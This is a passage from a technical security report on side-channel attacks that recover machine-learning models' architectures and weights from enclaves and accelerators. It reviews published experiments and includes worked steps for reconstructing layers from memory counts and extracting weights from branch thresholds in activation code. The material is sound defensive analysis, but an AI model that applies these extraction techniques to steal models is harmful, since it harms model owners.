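Llama-3-8B in llama.cpp's 8-bit format appears to meet the first two conditions. Meta describes the model as a standard, dense transformer, and every group of 32 weights takes 34 bytes. The third depends on the chip, so only measurement can confirm it. Timing could also depend on the weights indirectly. If some values made the chip draw more power and it lowered its clock speed in response, the "machine state" would depend on the weights, and holding it fixed in the equation would hide a leak.

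### A limit by counting

Even if job times depended on the weights, copying a whole model from them would take a long time. Eight billion weights at 8 bits each contain about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ bits. Generating one token takes 225 matrix jobs, seven for each of the 32 layers and one for the vocabulary. If the host could distinguish about a thousand durations for each job, it would collect about 10 bits per job, or 2,250 bits per token. Even if every bit gave new information about the weights, the host would need more than 28 million tokens.

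That assumption is generous to the attacker, but 29 million tokens would take only 26 days at the speed the formula predicts for the Jetson, about 78 milliseconds per token. An attacker who owns the device could wait that long. The protection comes mainly from the independence argument, under which each job contributes no bits, and the count is only a secondary safeguard.

An attacker may also accept less precise weights. In Kurt's tests, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with about 4.7 bits per weight scored 69.2 on average over five benchmarks, against 69.5 for the original model. Stealing that version would take about 17 million tokens by the same calculation. If the victim had only slightly retrained a public model, the attacker would need only the differences between the two models' weights, which could be far smaller.

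The limit also depends on how coarse the channel is. Each generated token takes about 7.5 billion multiplications. A channel that leaked one bit from every multiplication, perhaps by tracing the program instruction by instruction, would lower the minimum to nine tokens.

The count does not apply to surrogate models, which imitate the victim's behaviour without having the same weights. An attacker can train a surrogate on the victim's answers, which come through normal use of the model, so the capacity of the timing channel does not limit them. The surrogate also does not need 6.4 × 10¹⁰ bits about the original, because it can learn most of its language ability from other text or start from a public model. A trace may help the attacker choose a suitable architecture, but the information about behaviour comes from the answers.

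### How each premise can fail

When weights are compressed instead of stored at a fixed size, the space a matrix takes depends on their values. A program can store common values in fewer bits and rare ones in more, so a matrix with many similar weights takes less space than one with varied weights. Pruning, which sets unimportant weights to zero, also makes the size depend on the weights if the file leaves out the zeros. The enclave still requests memory before it reads the weights, as in TZ-LLM, but the size in the model's description would depend on the weights' values.

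Compressed matrix sizes do leak information about the weights, but very little. Each size is a number of fewer than 30 bits, so all 226 matrices of Llama-3-8B would give the host fewer than 7,000 bits, and it would receive the same numbers every time the model loaded. These might be enough to recognise a particular model or notice that its owner had updated it, but not to reconstruct eight billion weights.

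The choice of storage formats can have a similar effect. If a developer measures which matrices tolerate 4-bit storage and gives the others more bits per weight, the pattern of sizes depends slightly on the weights. With the 14 formats that Kurt tested, this adds fewer than four bits of information per matrix.

Skipping zeros breaks the assumption that computation is dense, and it could be more serious than compression. A job's duration would then depend on how many of the weights and inputs were zero. The inputs to all but the earliest matrices come from earlier calculations, which combine the weights with the user's prompt. An attacker who can choose prompts could therefore get a new measurement from each one, whereas the size of a compressed file never changes. Llama-3-8B offers little opportunity for this because its activation function, unlike ReLU, rarely produces an exact zero.

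In a mixture-of-experts model, the work done also depends on the data. Suppose each level has eight expert sub-networks and sends every token to two of them. There are 28 possible pairs, so the choice carries up to 4.8 bits per token at each level, or up to about 154 bits over 32 levels. The choice depends on the weights as well as the prompt, so it carries information about both. Although TZ-LLM loads all the experts, job times could still reveal the choice if the NPU runs only the chosen ones, because during prompt processing an expert that receives many tokens takes longer than one that receives few.

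Some models use early exit, stopping before the last layer once an intermediate result looks good enough. The number of jobs would then reveal where the model stopped, which gives up to five bits per token for a model with 32 layers. TZ-LLM loads every layer anyway, but the host could still count the jobs.

Finally, the chip itself may take longer to process some numbers than others, even though the program treats them all alike. Dense computation and fixed-size storage do not prevent this. How much such differences reveal in practice has to be measured by experiment. Researchers have found cases in which each kind of premise fails.

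### When the architecture is already public

An attacker would learn almost nothing new from the whole reconstruction of Llama-3-8B. Meta released the model's weights on 18 April 2024, and the configuration file includes details that the sizes do not show, such as the number of heads. If a company had retrained the model, the host could recognise the original from the list of sizes. But a company that complied with Meta's licence would already have disclosed this, because the licence requires anyone who distributes a product based on the model to display "Built with Meta Llama 3", and the name of a retrained model must begin with "Llama 3".

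The independence argument applies to what such a company wants to keep secret, which is how it changed the weights. Every retrained version with the same architecture and format produces the same traces for texts of the same length, so the host could not tell them apart by sizes and job times. If the company kept its changes in separate small matrices instead of merging them into the original weights, the host would learn the sizes of those matrices but not their values.

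The leak does more harm when a company has designed its own architecture. Ellis and colleagues note that providers commonly keep the width, depth and number of weights of their models secret. If each tensor has its own memory request, a host could read the width and depth from a list of allocations and easily calculate the total number of weights.

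## Experiments that recover a model's architecture

Researchers have recovered neural network architectures in the laboratory by counting memory transfers, by timing work on a GPU and by interrupting a program after each instruction. Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, the usual type for recognising images. The attackers rarely had exactly the information a host has when it allocates memory and schedules jobs for a protected language model.

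### Counting reads and writes

A convolutional layer slides small square filters across an image. At each position, it multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. An image can have several channels, such as red, green and blue, and each filter covers all of them. If a layer has K filters, each R numbers wide and R tall, and its input has C channels, the layer has R² × C × K weights and produces a new image with K channels. The designer also chooses the stride, which is how far the filter moves between positions, and the padding, which is a border added around the image. For an input of width X, the output width is

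(X − R + 2 × padding) / stride + 1

A few large filters can have the same number of weights as many small ones, so the number of weights does not determine a convolutional layer's shape. Weerasena and Mishra (2023), in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, resolved this ambiguity by counting reads and writes inside an accelerator. In a dataflow accelerator, small processing elements pass numbers directly to one another, so the chip accesses memory less often. A buffer supplies the elements with weights and inputs, and the attacker counts the transfers to and from it without seeing the values.

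Layer boundaries are fairly easy to find. The accelerator finishes each layer before it starts the next, writing the output to main memory and then reading it back as the next layer's input. A read from an address the chip has just written therefore marks the start of a new layer. Some accelerators also change the connections between their processing elements before each layer, and that configuration traffic marks the boundary too.

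The counts then give the type of layer. A fully connected layer is a plain matrix, like those in a transformer. It uses each weight only once per image, so the number of weight reads equals the number of inputs times the number of outputs. In the image classifier AlexNet, the first fully connected layer has 9,216 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and the simulated accelerator read 37,748,736 weights, exactly the product of the two. This equality does not hold for a convolutional layer, which reuses each weight at many positions.

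Weerasena and Mishra use AlexNet's second convolutional layer as a worked example of recovering sizes. The accelerator reads 614,400 weights, and the attacker knows from the previous layer that the input has 96 channels. The filter width squared times the number of filters must therefore be 6,400, which leaves nine possible widths from 2 to 80. The chip places whole filter rows on its lines of processing elements, and the attacker can tell from the first reads that ten elements in each line are active. This rules out widths of 4 and 8, because neither divides ten. The attacker gets the output width, 27, from the point where the pattern of input reads repeats, then calculates the stride and padding for each remaining filter width. Only a width of 5 gives whole numbers for both. That width implies 256 filters, so the layer should produce 27 × 27 × 256 = 186,624 outputs, which matches the number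 of writes.

Weerasena and Mishra tried the method on four image networks, LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and YOLOv2, the largest of which has 28 layers. Every run on six simulated accelerators produced a single architecture, the correct one. Two of the accelerator designs gave the same results when built on a programmable chip. An earlier attack by Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018), which used only the traffic between main memory and the accelerator, had left 24 candidate architectures for AlexNet.

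These results depend on an attacker who knows the accelerator's design and the size of the input image, and who can count transfers cycle by cycle during the first part of each layer. Weerasena and Mishra describe several ways to get the counts: probing the chip's wiring, planting a malicious circuit during manufacture, or reading the accelerator's performance counters from compromised firmware or a compromised operating system. An ordinary host could use only the performance counters, but their hardware test used planted circuits.

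A host that only supplies memory would still learn the most important number, because a request for 614,400 weights reveals as much as a count of 614,400 reads. The job's duration could reveal some of the rest. In the simulation, 40 processing elements were active and the layer took 11,197,441 cycles. The elements loaded the weights in 15,360 batches of 40, and each batch took 729 cycles, with one cycle left over. The output has 27 × 27 = 729 positions, so a host that knew how many elements were active could calculate the output width from the size and duration. Job times add information beyond the sizes for convolutional networks, but for a transformer they mostly repeat what the sizes reveal. However, the simulation assumed that every load finishes within one cycle. On a real NPU, the elements also wait for memory, so the division would rarely be this exact.

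DeepSniffer, an older attack, targeted GPUs. In an early version of the work, *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019), the attacker has physical access to the device and taps the memory bus and the link between the processor and the GPU. The attacker uses only the addresses, so encrypting the data does not stop the attack. DeepSniffer learns from examples how features such as the volume of reads and writes relate to types of layer, and which layers usually follow one another. It does not need equations for a particular chip, and the attacker does not need to know the family of network or the software that runs it. A host that allocates memory has a coarser view than DeepSniffer's attacker, since it sees the location and size of each block but not the individual accesses. However, it does not need to open the device.

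### Timing turns on a GPU

The closest experiment on job durations is in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026). The attacker is an unprivileged program that shares an Nvidia GPU with the victim. It cannot see the victim's jobs, so it infers their length from its own delays.

When two programs share a GPU, the GPU alternates between them. Kim and colleagues found that each turn lasts at most about 2 milliseconds. Their program repeatedly runs an empty loop that needs 2.5 milliseconds, so the GPU has to pause the loop and give the victim program a turn before finishing it. The loop's measured time therefore includes the victim's turn. If the loop takes 3.2 milliseconds, and switching accounts for 0.2 of them, the victim's turn lasted about 0.5 milliseconds. Repeating the loop gives the durations of a series of the victim's turns.

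The victim was training one of 20 image networks from the VGG, ResNet and ShuffleNet families. Larger networks left longer patterns. VGG-13 has two more layers than VGG-11, and its pattern extended over more turns. The ShuffleNet versions left patterns of similar length but with different durations. For each network, Kim and colleagues recorded 100 passes through a set of 4,000 images. They trained a classifier on these recordings and then tested whether it could identify the network from a recording of a single new pass.

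The classifier's F1 score averaged 94.4 percent over three generations of GPU, the RTX 2080 Ti, 3080 and 4090. F1 combines the share of the classifier's answers that are right with the share of each network's recordings that it recognises. When the victim trained on images that the attacker had never used, the average was 94.0 percent. Random guessing among 20 networks would be right 5 percent of the time.

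Other programs on the GPU made the attack less reliable. On the RTX 4090, the score fell to 85.9 percent when the same number of background programs ran during preparation and attack. When the number differed, the score averaged 67.7 percent and fell as low as 50.2 percent.

The classifier chooses from a list of 20 networks, which is much easier than working out an unknown design. Given a network that was not on the list, it would presumably still name one of the 20. Training repeats the same operations, so an attacker gets many more chances to observe them than a single prompt would offer. A turn ends after about 2 milliseconds whether or not the work is finished, so the durations do not correspond exactly to layers.

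Kim and colleagues could tell VGG-11 from VGG-13 by job durations inferred from delays, even though another program's scheduling made those durations imprecise. The host in a system like TZ-LLM schedules the jobs itself, so it can time them more precisely, which should be enough to recognise a known language model. Measuring the layers of an unfamiliar model is a different task, which Kim and colleagues did not attempt.

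An earlier attack, *Leaky DNN* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), recovered details of the architecture and layer dimensions from delays when a GPU switches between programs, according to Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*. Kim and colleagues add that the attackers used the GPU's performance counters to infer design settings of three networks, including VGG-16, that were training in another virtual machine on the same GPU. Nvidia had already restricted these counters to privileged users, so the attackers installed an older graphics driver in their own virtual machine, which a host that controls the driver would not need to do.

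O'Brien Weiss (2023), in *A Model Extraction Attack on Deep Neural Networks Running on GPUs*, predicted a network's architecture from aggregate GPU profiles instead of measurements over time. This suggests that totals could help a host narrow down the possible architectures even if it cannot separate one job from the next, as may be the case with FlexServe.

### Reconstructing a network from its instructions

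None of these networks ran inside an enclave. *DNN Latency Sequencing*, which Park, Kong and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, reports an attack on networks inside Intel SGX enclaves. A hostile host can reconstruct the network by single-stepping the enclave and recording how long each instruction takes and which page the enclave is using.

The timing of a single instruction reveals almost nothing, because most instructions take only a few processor cycles and the measurement is noisy. A long series of timings reveals more. A routine that multiplies matrices produces a different timing pattern from one that adds biases, and the order in which a program calls such routines depends on the network's layers.

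The attacker prepares by running 300 random networks with the same software as the victim and labelling each reading with the routine that produced it. The attacker then trains a neural network on these examples to recognise routines by their timing, and studies the software to learn which routines each type of layer uses. Studying the software takes some manual work, and the attacker has to redo parts of it when the software version changes.

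During the attack, the host records the victim 50 times and averages the recordings. Some runs miss an instruction or merge two, so the host uses the page numbers to align the recordings. If the instruction count for a page differs between runs, the host keeps the runs with the most common count. The trained network then assigns a routine to each reading, and the host merges consecutive readings assigned to the same routine, which reduces millions of readings to a short list of routines.

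This list gives the number and types of layers. In Darknet, one of the software libraries that Park and colleagues tested, the program returns to the same routine before each layer, which marks the boundaries. A convolutional layer then typically calls routines for matrix multiplication, adding biases and applying an activation function, while a pooling layer, which shrinks an image by combining neighbouring values, uses one routine. Darknet also has separate code for each activation function, so the attacker can usually tell which one a layer applies, something memory sizes cannot reveal. If an error produces a list that matches no known layer, the attacker chooses the layer that matches most closely.

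The attacker works out layer sizes by counting how many times loops run. To do this, the attacker uses a statistical model that identifies short stretches of branch-free code within a routine and estimates the order in which they ran. In a fully connected layer, for example, the loop that adds biases runs once for each output, so it would run twice for the layer with two rows and three columns at the start of this report. Other loop counts give the number of filters and their width, and the attacker can calculate the stride and padding from the formula for a convolution's output width.

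Park and colleagues tested the attack on 100 random networks with each of three libraries. The table shows how often they recovered each property.

| Property | Darknet | TensorFlow Lite | ONNX Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Type of layer | 96–100%, depending on type | 100% | 100% |
| Number of filters | 96% | 89% | 83% |
| Filter width | 98% | 100% | 92% |
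| Output width of a convolution | 99% | 88% | 88% |
| Outputs of a fully connected layer | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Window size of a max-pooling layer | 71% | 58% | 72% |
| **Average per network** | **97.3%** | **96.4%** | **93.6%** |

For the averages in the last row, Park and colleagues scored each network by the percentage of its components they had identified correctly. A network with one error among 40 components would score 97.5 percent, even though its reconstruction contained a mistake. The lowest scores for a single network were 75.0 percent with Darknet, 68.2 with TensorFlow Lite and 65.5 with ONNX Runtime. Pooling layers caused many of the errors. Most settings in Darknet affect several routines, so a mistake in reading one routine can be corrected from another, but the window size of a max-pooling layer shows up only in the loops of a single routine.

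The same generator produced the training and test networks. It picked from 24 layouts and from fixed lists of settings, so the test networks resembled those the attacker had studied. As a harder test, Park and colleagues reconstructed two published networks that follow none of the 24 layouts. For LeNet, they identified every layer type but got settings wrong in one convolutional layer and one pooling layer. For VGG-7, they got only one activation function wrong.

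### What the instruction-level attack requires

To prepare the attack, the attacker must know which library and version the enclave uses and have the compiled program to analyse. That is plausible for open-source software, but SGX also lets a company keep its program secret, as Park and colleagues point out when they discuss attacks that analyse a program file. A company could make the preparation harder by compiling its own modified library and loading it encrypted, though the attacker could still practise on the public version and hope that the timing patterns were similar.

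The attacker also has to run the victim model many times, which a host can do if it can submit its own inputs. To reduce noise, the host can also reserve a processor core for the enclave and fix the clock speed, as Park and colleagues did. They assumed that the attacker knows the input image's size and that the image is square.

The attack gives far more detail than job times do. It collected about four million readings on average from a Darknet victim. A host that timed one job per matrix would get only five durations from LeNet, which has two convolutional and three fully connected layers. The attack's high accuracy therefore does not show that job durations alone would work as well.

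The method also works only on networks that run on the CPU. In TZ-LLM, the host could at most step through attention and normalisation, because the matrix multiplications run on the NPU. Park and colleagues argue that their analysis would also work on TrustZone, AMD SEV and Intel TDX, because other researchers have interrupted programs on those systems in similar ways. However, they tested it only on convolutional networks running in SGX.

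A language model would also produce a much longer recording. Llama-3-8B needs about 7.5 billion multiplications per token. Even if every instruction performed 16 multiplications, the recording would have about 470 million entries, more than 100 times as many as the average recording of a Darknet victim, and the attacker would want 50 such recordings. But the layers of a transformer are identical in shape, so an attacker could record one in detail and only count the others.

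### Why older cache attacks transfer poorly

Before these attacks, researchers had recovered architectures from ordinary programs by watching the processor's cache. *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepRecon, in which the attacker and the victim share a copy of the TensorFlow library in memory. The attacker removes certain lines of the library's code from the cache, waits, and times how long they take to reload. A fast load means the victim has just used that code. From the order of the victim's calls to the library, Hong and colleagues reconstructed the architectures of two large image networks after watching each process a single input.

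The main condition for this attack is that the attacker and the victim share a copy of the code, which the attacker can remove from the cache and reload. An enclave does not meet this condition, because SGX does not let it share memory pages with other programs in this way.

*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) infers a network's architecture from its matrix multiplications. Libraries divide a large multiplication into blocks that fit in the cache, and the number of blocks depends on the size of the matrices. Hong and colleagues report that the attack reduced the number of possible architectures for one network from 10³⁵ to 16. It can work without shared memory, but the attacker must know which multiplication routine is used. The attack also requires a cache that is shared by all processor cores and keeps copies of the data in each core's private cache. Intel now supports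 SGX only on its Xeon processors, and Park and colleagues note that the shared caches of modern Xeons no longer keep these copies.

Enclaves are still vulnerable to cache attacks. A host can run its own program on the same core as the enclave and monitor the smaller caches there, which an ordinary program may be unable to do. Researchers have monitored SGX enclaves this way since at least 2017. But the method used in DeepRecon and Cache Telepathy transfers poorly to enclaves, so neither result is good evidence of what a host could learn from a protected model.

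### What a stolen architecture is worth

An attacker who has only the architecture cannot run the model. They would still have to pay the full cost of training, and Mohammadi and colleagues cite estimates that this is over $100 million for a model such as GPT-4. Knowing the size of each layer saves them only the cost of finding a good design. *How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time*, a study of architecture theft from cloud services, argues that a design can be worth stealing when its developer has put great effort into finding a unique architecture.

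Knowing the architecture can also help with other attacks. Park and colleagues measured this with adversarial examples, images with small changes that cause a network to misclassify them. An attacker who lacks the victim's weights can train a substitute network, find changes that fool it, and try the altered images on the victim. This tends to work better when the two networks have similar architectures.

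The experiment used 500 altered test images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. The table shows how often the victim misclassified the images for each network the attacker used to prepare them.

| Attacker's substitute | Victim: LeNet | Victim: VGG-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed architecture | 57.8% | 83.4% |
| VGG-16 | 32.0% | 46.0% |
| ResNet50 | 4.0% | 39.6% |
| AlexNet | 34.0% | 41.6% |
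| MobileNet | 2.0% | 43.4% |
| 50 random networks | 33.9% | 46.3% |

The reconstructed architecture did much better than any of the alternatives, even for LeNet, where the reconstruction contained mistakes. An approximate copy may therefore be good enough. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices* reports a similar result for DeepSniffer. Knowing the architecture raised the success rate of targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives, from 14.6–25.5 percent to 75.9 percent.

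However, Park and colleagues trained the victim and the substitute on the same collection of images. An attacker without similar data would probably do worse, and the experiment does not separate the benefit of knowing the architecture from that of having the right data. The alternatives were also a fairly weak comparison for LeNet, since a substitute such as MobileNet hardly worked. An attacker who could try several public networks would pick the best one, which against LeNet would have been AlexNet, with 34 percent.

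There is less evidence on surrogate models. Hong and colleagues illustrate the threat with a scenario they did not test, in which an attacker learns a virus scanner's architecture through the cache, trains a surrogate on public examples of malicious software, and uses it to develop a virus that the scanner misses. The attack is stealthy because the attacker never has to submit test files to the real scanner. Park and colleagues add that many methods for copying a model from its answers assume the attacker already knows the architecture, and that HyperTheft, an attack that targets the functionality of networks in AMD enclaves, is more accurate when the attacker does.

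None of these measurements involved a language model. A surrogate that starts from a public language model does not need to match the victim's width or number of layers, so knowing the exact architecture may help less than it does with a small image classifier. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for protecting the weights of language models in data-centre GPU memory, treats timing attacks on shared connections as out of scope. It describes them as revealing only coarse properties, such as size or architecture, and as much weaker than attacks that recover weights.

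### No test on a protected language model

There appears to be no published experiment that recovers a language model's architecture from an enclave's memory requests or from the durations of secure NPU jobs alone. The calculation for Llama-3-8B shows that these signals should contain information about the architecture, and the experiments on image networks show that attackers can use similar information.

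*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of enclaves for AI agents, finds that researchers have not systematically studied side channels specific to transformers in enclaves, such as those from attention and the key-value cache. In their survey, Mohammadi and colleagues also list threats to transformers as a direction for future research.

The closest experiment on real language models aimed to learn the length of a model's answers rather than its architecture, and it did not involve an enclave. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), a program without special privileges ran on one GPU while a language model ran on another and kept part of its data in the computer's main memory. The two competed for access to that memory, so by timing its own work, the program could detect when the model was generating text and estimate the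 answer's length. This worked for models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. When the models decided for themselves when to stop, the attack succeeded in six of nine trials with the three larger models. On most models, it sorted answers into short, medium and long no better than a simple measure of how busy the GPU was.

A direct test would have to account for factors that the calculation leaves out, such as TZ-LLM's split allocations, the time taken to switch the NPU and changes in its clock speed. A transformer gives the attacker some help that an image network does not, because the same few matrix sizes repeat in every layer and an error in one layer would stand out against the others. Wang and colleagues ran four language models on their board. Comparing the requests and job times from those runs with the models' published architectures would show how much of the calculation holds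 in practice.

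## Experiments that recover weights through finer channels

At least four published attacks have recovered a neural network's weights, or working substitutes for them, through weaknesses in enclaves. The attackers tracked which branch of a program ran, compared encrypted memory before and after each write, read the processor's power meter, or changed the processor's floating-point settings. None relied on memory sizes or job times. The models were far smaller than a language model.

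### How a branch can reveal a weight

A neuron is one row of a layer's matrix, together with its bias and activation function. Many activation functions use the exponential function eˣ, including the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Software libraries compute eˣ with different code for different ranges of x, and the version in Intel's library for SGX has 11 such cases. When x is above about 88.72, the result is too large for a 32-bit number, so the function returns after 17 instructions. When x is below about −103.97, the result rounds to zero and the function returns after 18. The source code is public, so an attacker knows the thresholds between cases.

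Spielman and colleagues turned these thresholds into a method for calculating weights. For a neuron with one input x, the number that goes into the exponential function is w·x + b, where w is the secret weight and b the secret bias. The attacker chooses x and observes which case runs. If a tiny increase in x changes the case, the sum has just crossed a known threshold t, so

w·x + b = t

One crossing gives one equation with two unknowns, so the attacker needs a second threshold. The library has thresholds at 0.3466 and 1.0397, for example. Suppose the sum is positive and the case changes at x = 0.058 and again at x = 0.925. Then

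0.058w + b = 0.3466

0.925w + b = 1.0397

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.867w = 0.6931, so w is 0.8. Putting this back into either equation gives b = 0.3.

To find a crossing, the attacker starts with one input on each side of it, tries the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the crossing. Each step takes one run of the network, and 20 steps narrow the range by a factor of about a million.

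A neuron with 11 inputs has 11 weights and a bias, so the attacker needs 12 crossings. For each crossing, the attacker sets ten inputs to random values and varies the eleventh to find it. The crossings must involve at least two different thresholds, because with only one threshold the attacker could multiply all the weights by any number, adjust the bias to match, and still satisfy every equation.

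### Recovering a first layer from an SGX enclave

Spielman and colleagues tested this on a network that predicts insurance costs. Its first layer has 11 inputs and 100 neurons, so it has 1,100 weights and 100 biases. The network ran in an SGX enclave using TensorFlow Microlite, a library for microcontrollers. The first layer's activation function was the plain exponential, which is unusual but made the leak easier to demonstrate.

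The host single-stepped the enclave and identified each case by how many instructions ran on the exponential function's page before the program moved to another page. The program calls the function once for each of the 100 neurons, always in the same order, so a single run shows every neuron's case.

For a rough calibration, the attacker first sets one input to a large value, such as 100, and repeatedly multiplies it by ten until the sum passes one of the two outermost thresholds. The weight is positive if the sum passes the upper threshold and negative if it passes the lower one. The search then uses these outer thresholds because a large enough input can always reach them. The thresholds near zero are symmetric, so the case there does not reveal the sum's sign.

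After 20 search steps for each weight and bias, the average error was 0.8 percent and the largest was 450 percent. After 25 steps, the average had fallen to 0.05 percent and the largest to 26 percent. Further steps reduced the largest error only to about 15 percent. Spielman and colleagues suspect that rounding errors affect neurons with very small weights. In a test with 25 steps, using three extra crossings per neuron reduced the largest error by 28 percent.

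At 20 steps each, 1,200 values take 24,000 runs, plus the calibration. In a sample log from the attack, 1,439 runs took 953 seconds, so the whole layer would take about four and a half hours at that rate. An older method that copies a model from its answers needs around 100 queries per parameter and the model's output probabilities, whereas Spielman and colleagues did not need the outputs. The comparison is rough because the older figure comes from networks that sort inputs into classes, while the insurance network predicts a number.

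The attacker must fully control the host, have the enclave's source code, know the network's architecture and be able to submit any numbers as inputs. If the host timed only the layer as a whole, it would get one duration for all 100 neurons. An early return in one neuron would shorten that duration very slightly, without showing which neuron had caused it.

### Why deeper layers are harder

Once the attacker knows the first layer's weights, they can work backwards from a desired output to the input that produces it. In principle, they can then feed chosen numbers into the second layer and repeat the attack, but the first layer's activation function limits which numbers that layer can produce.

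Spielman and colleagues recovered the first layer of a small network trained to multiply two numbers. The network has four sigmoid neurons in its first layer and eight in its second. They exploited a branch in TensorFlow's sigmoid code that returns 1 immediately for any sum above about 16.6. After 30 steps, the average error was below 0.01 percent.

In the second layer, each neuron receives four numbers between 0 and 1. If its weights are smaller than 1, the weighted inputs add up to less than 4, far below the exponential function's outer threshold of 88.72, so the attacker has to use the thresholds near zero, which do not show the sign. For the first neuron in this layer, Spielman and colleagues found 35 sets of inputs that reached a threshold. Five would have been enough to find its four weights and one bias if they had known the signs, but without the signs they could not solve the equations.

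They suggest, but did not test, a combined attack that keeps the recovered weights fixed in a copy of the network and trains the remaining layers on the victim network's outputs. This might suit image networks with many of their weights in the early layers.

### Which libraries have such branches

Whether a network leaks in this way depends on the library and on how the developer compiles it. Spielman and colleagues examined four activation functions in several popular libraries. In the table, "leaks" means that the code's path or memory accesses depend on the input.

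| Library | ReLU | Exponential | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Microlite in SGX, compiled without optimisation | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Microlite in SGX, optimised for size | No leak found | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Microlite on Linux, optimised for size | No leak found | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite | No leak found | Leaks | No leak found | No leak found |
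| TensorFlow on a CPU | No leak found | No leak found | No leak found | No leak found |
| PyTorch | No leak found | Not applicable | Leaks | Depends on the processor |

The first two rows use the same source code. Without optimisation, the compiler turned ReLU into a branch whose path differed by a single instruction depending on whether the input was positive. With optimisation, it used instructions that choose between two values without branching, which is safer but was a side effect of making the program smaller.

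ReLU's only threshold is zero, and multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by the same positive number does not change where the crossings occur. Even where ReLU leaks, the crossings would therefore reveal the weights and bias only up to a common factor.

Larger libraries often process several numbers with one instruction. Branches slow this kind of code down, so programmers tend to avoid them. PyTorch's softmax, which turns scores into proportions that add up to 1, uses such code if the processor supports it. An SGX enclave usually has to rely on the host for that information, so a hostile host could falsely report that the processor lacks support and make the enclave run the version that leaks.

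This matters for language models because transformers use softmax in attention, and many use other functions based on the exponential. The survey does not cover llama.cpp, which TZ-LLM is based on.

### A working copy from encrypted memory

A different attack exploits the encryption of memory itself. AMD SEV encrypts a virtual machine's memory deterministically, so writing the same value to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. For each block of memory, the processor calculates a mask from the address and encrypts the value as

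ciphertext = P(value ⊕ mask) ⊕ mask

where P is the encryption function and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. A host that can read the ciphertext cannot decrypt it, but it can tell whether a write has changed the value.

Two floating-point results are rarely identical by chance, but activation functions make repeats much more common. With ReLU, for example, many results are exactly zero. If the program writes two zeros in a row to the same address, the ciphertext stays the same. The pattern of unchanged ciphertexts therefore depends on intermediate results, which depend on the weights and the input.

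Yuan, Liu and colleagues, in *HyperTheft* (2024), trained a neural network, the generator, to turn a recording of this pattern into weights for a surrogate model, rather than trying to calculate the victim's individual weights. The attacker first collects data of the same general type as the victim's, such as photographs of other objects. Eight categories of photographs make 28 pairs. For each pair, the attacker trains a small network to tell the two categories apart and records its memory pattern. The generator then learns to turn each recording into weights that perform the same task as the recorded network. Training the generator took 30 rounds of 15 minutes each on one ordinary GPU.

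In the attack, the generator receives a recording from a victim whose categories were absent from the generator's training. One run of the victim is enough when there are two categories. For ten, the attacker records at least ten runs, one for each category, and generates a separate surrogate to recognise each category. The generator also adds random noise, so the attacker can produce several surrogates from the same recording and combine their predictions by vote.

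The table shows a selection of the results for image networks. The ranges cover different pairs or groups of categories and repeated runs.

| Images | Victim | Categories | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | ResNet | 2 | 90–95% | 86–89% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | LeNet | 2 | 90–95% | 77–83% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Vision Transformer | 2 | 94–98% | 91–97% |
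| Photographs (ImageNet) | ResNet | 10 | 90–95% | 68–73% |
| The same, with a deeper surrogate | ResNet | 10 | 90–95% | 76–83% |
| The same, with 21 votes | ResNet | 10 | 90–95% | 91–94% |

Yuan and colleagues generated more than 8,000 sets of weights and reported an overall accuracy of 77 to 97 percent, though the lowest result in their table is below that range. Guessing would be right half the time with two categories and a tenth of the time with ten.

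These results need some caution. Yuan and colleagues recorded the Vision Transformer with a tool for AMD's hardware, but they simulated the other recordings because the more precise hardware tool did not work with the firmware they needed. They report that simulated and real recordings matched for programs that could be recorded both ways, and that the attack still worked when the recording missed 63 of every 64 writes. Their published tables do not include a test with an unrelated recording, which would have shown how much of the accuracy came from the victim's recording and how much from training the generator on similar images.

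The Vision Transformer is the closest of these models to a language model, but the attack generated weights only for its attention layers, and the rest of the model was public. Yuan and colleagues chose this set-up because earlier designs put only the sensitive parts of large models in an enclave.

### Exact weights or a surrogate

Spielman and colleagues recovered the victim's actual weights, whereas Yuan and colleagues produced a network with different weights, and often a different architecture, that performs a similar task.

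Different weights can give exactly the same answers. In the small example layer, doubling the first row and its bias changes the output from 5 to 10. Halving the next layer's weights for that output cancels the change, so the rest of the network receives the same numbers as before. An attacker who wants to use the model therefore does not need the original weights.

A surrogate can still differ from the victim in ways that accuracy does not show. Yuan and colleagues measured one such difference with membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a particular image was in the victim's training data. Half of the images they tested were in the training data, so guessing would succeed 50 percent of the time. The attack succeeded 57 to 66 percent of the time with the surrogate's weights and 67 to 81 percent of the time with the victim's.

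The surrogate also reduces the data needed for further copying. To match the victim's accuracy, a model that started from the generated weights needed about 15 percent as many images as the victim's own training set, while a model trained from scratch on the victim's answers needed at least 80 percent. For a company worried about competitors, a good surrogate may do nearly as much damage as the exact weights.

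### Power readings and floating-point settings

*Deep-learning Model Extraction through Software-based Power Side-channel* (Zhang, Ding and Fei, 2023) uses power consumption, which can vary with the numbers a processor handles. Intel processors report their power use to software, so the attacker does not need to attach a probe. According to Park and colleagues, the attack recovers parameters from models in SGX enclaves but has been shown to work only for models that use ReLU.

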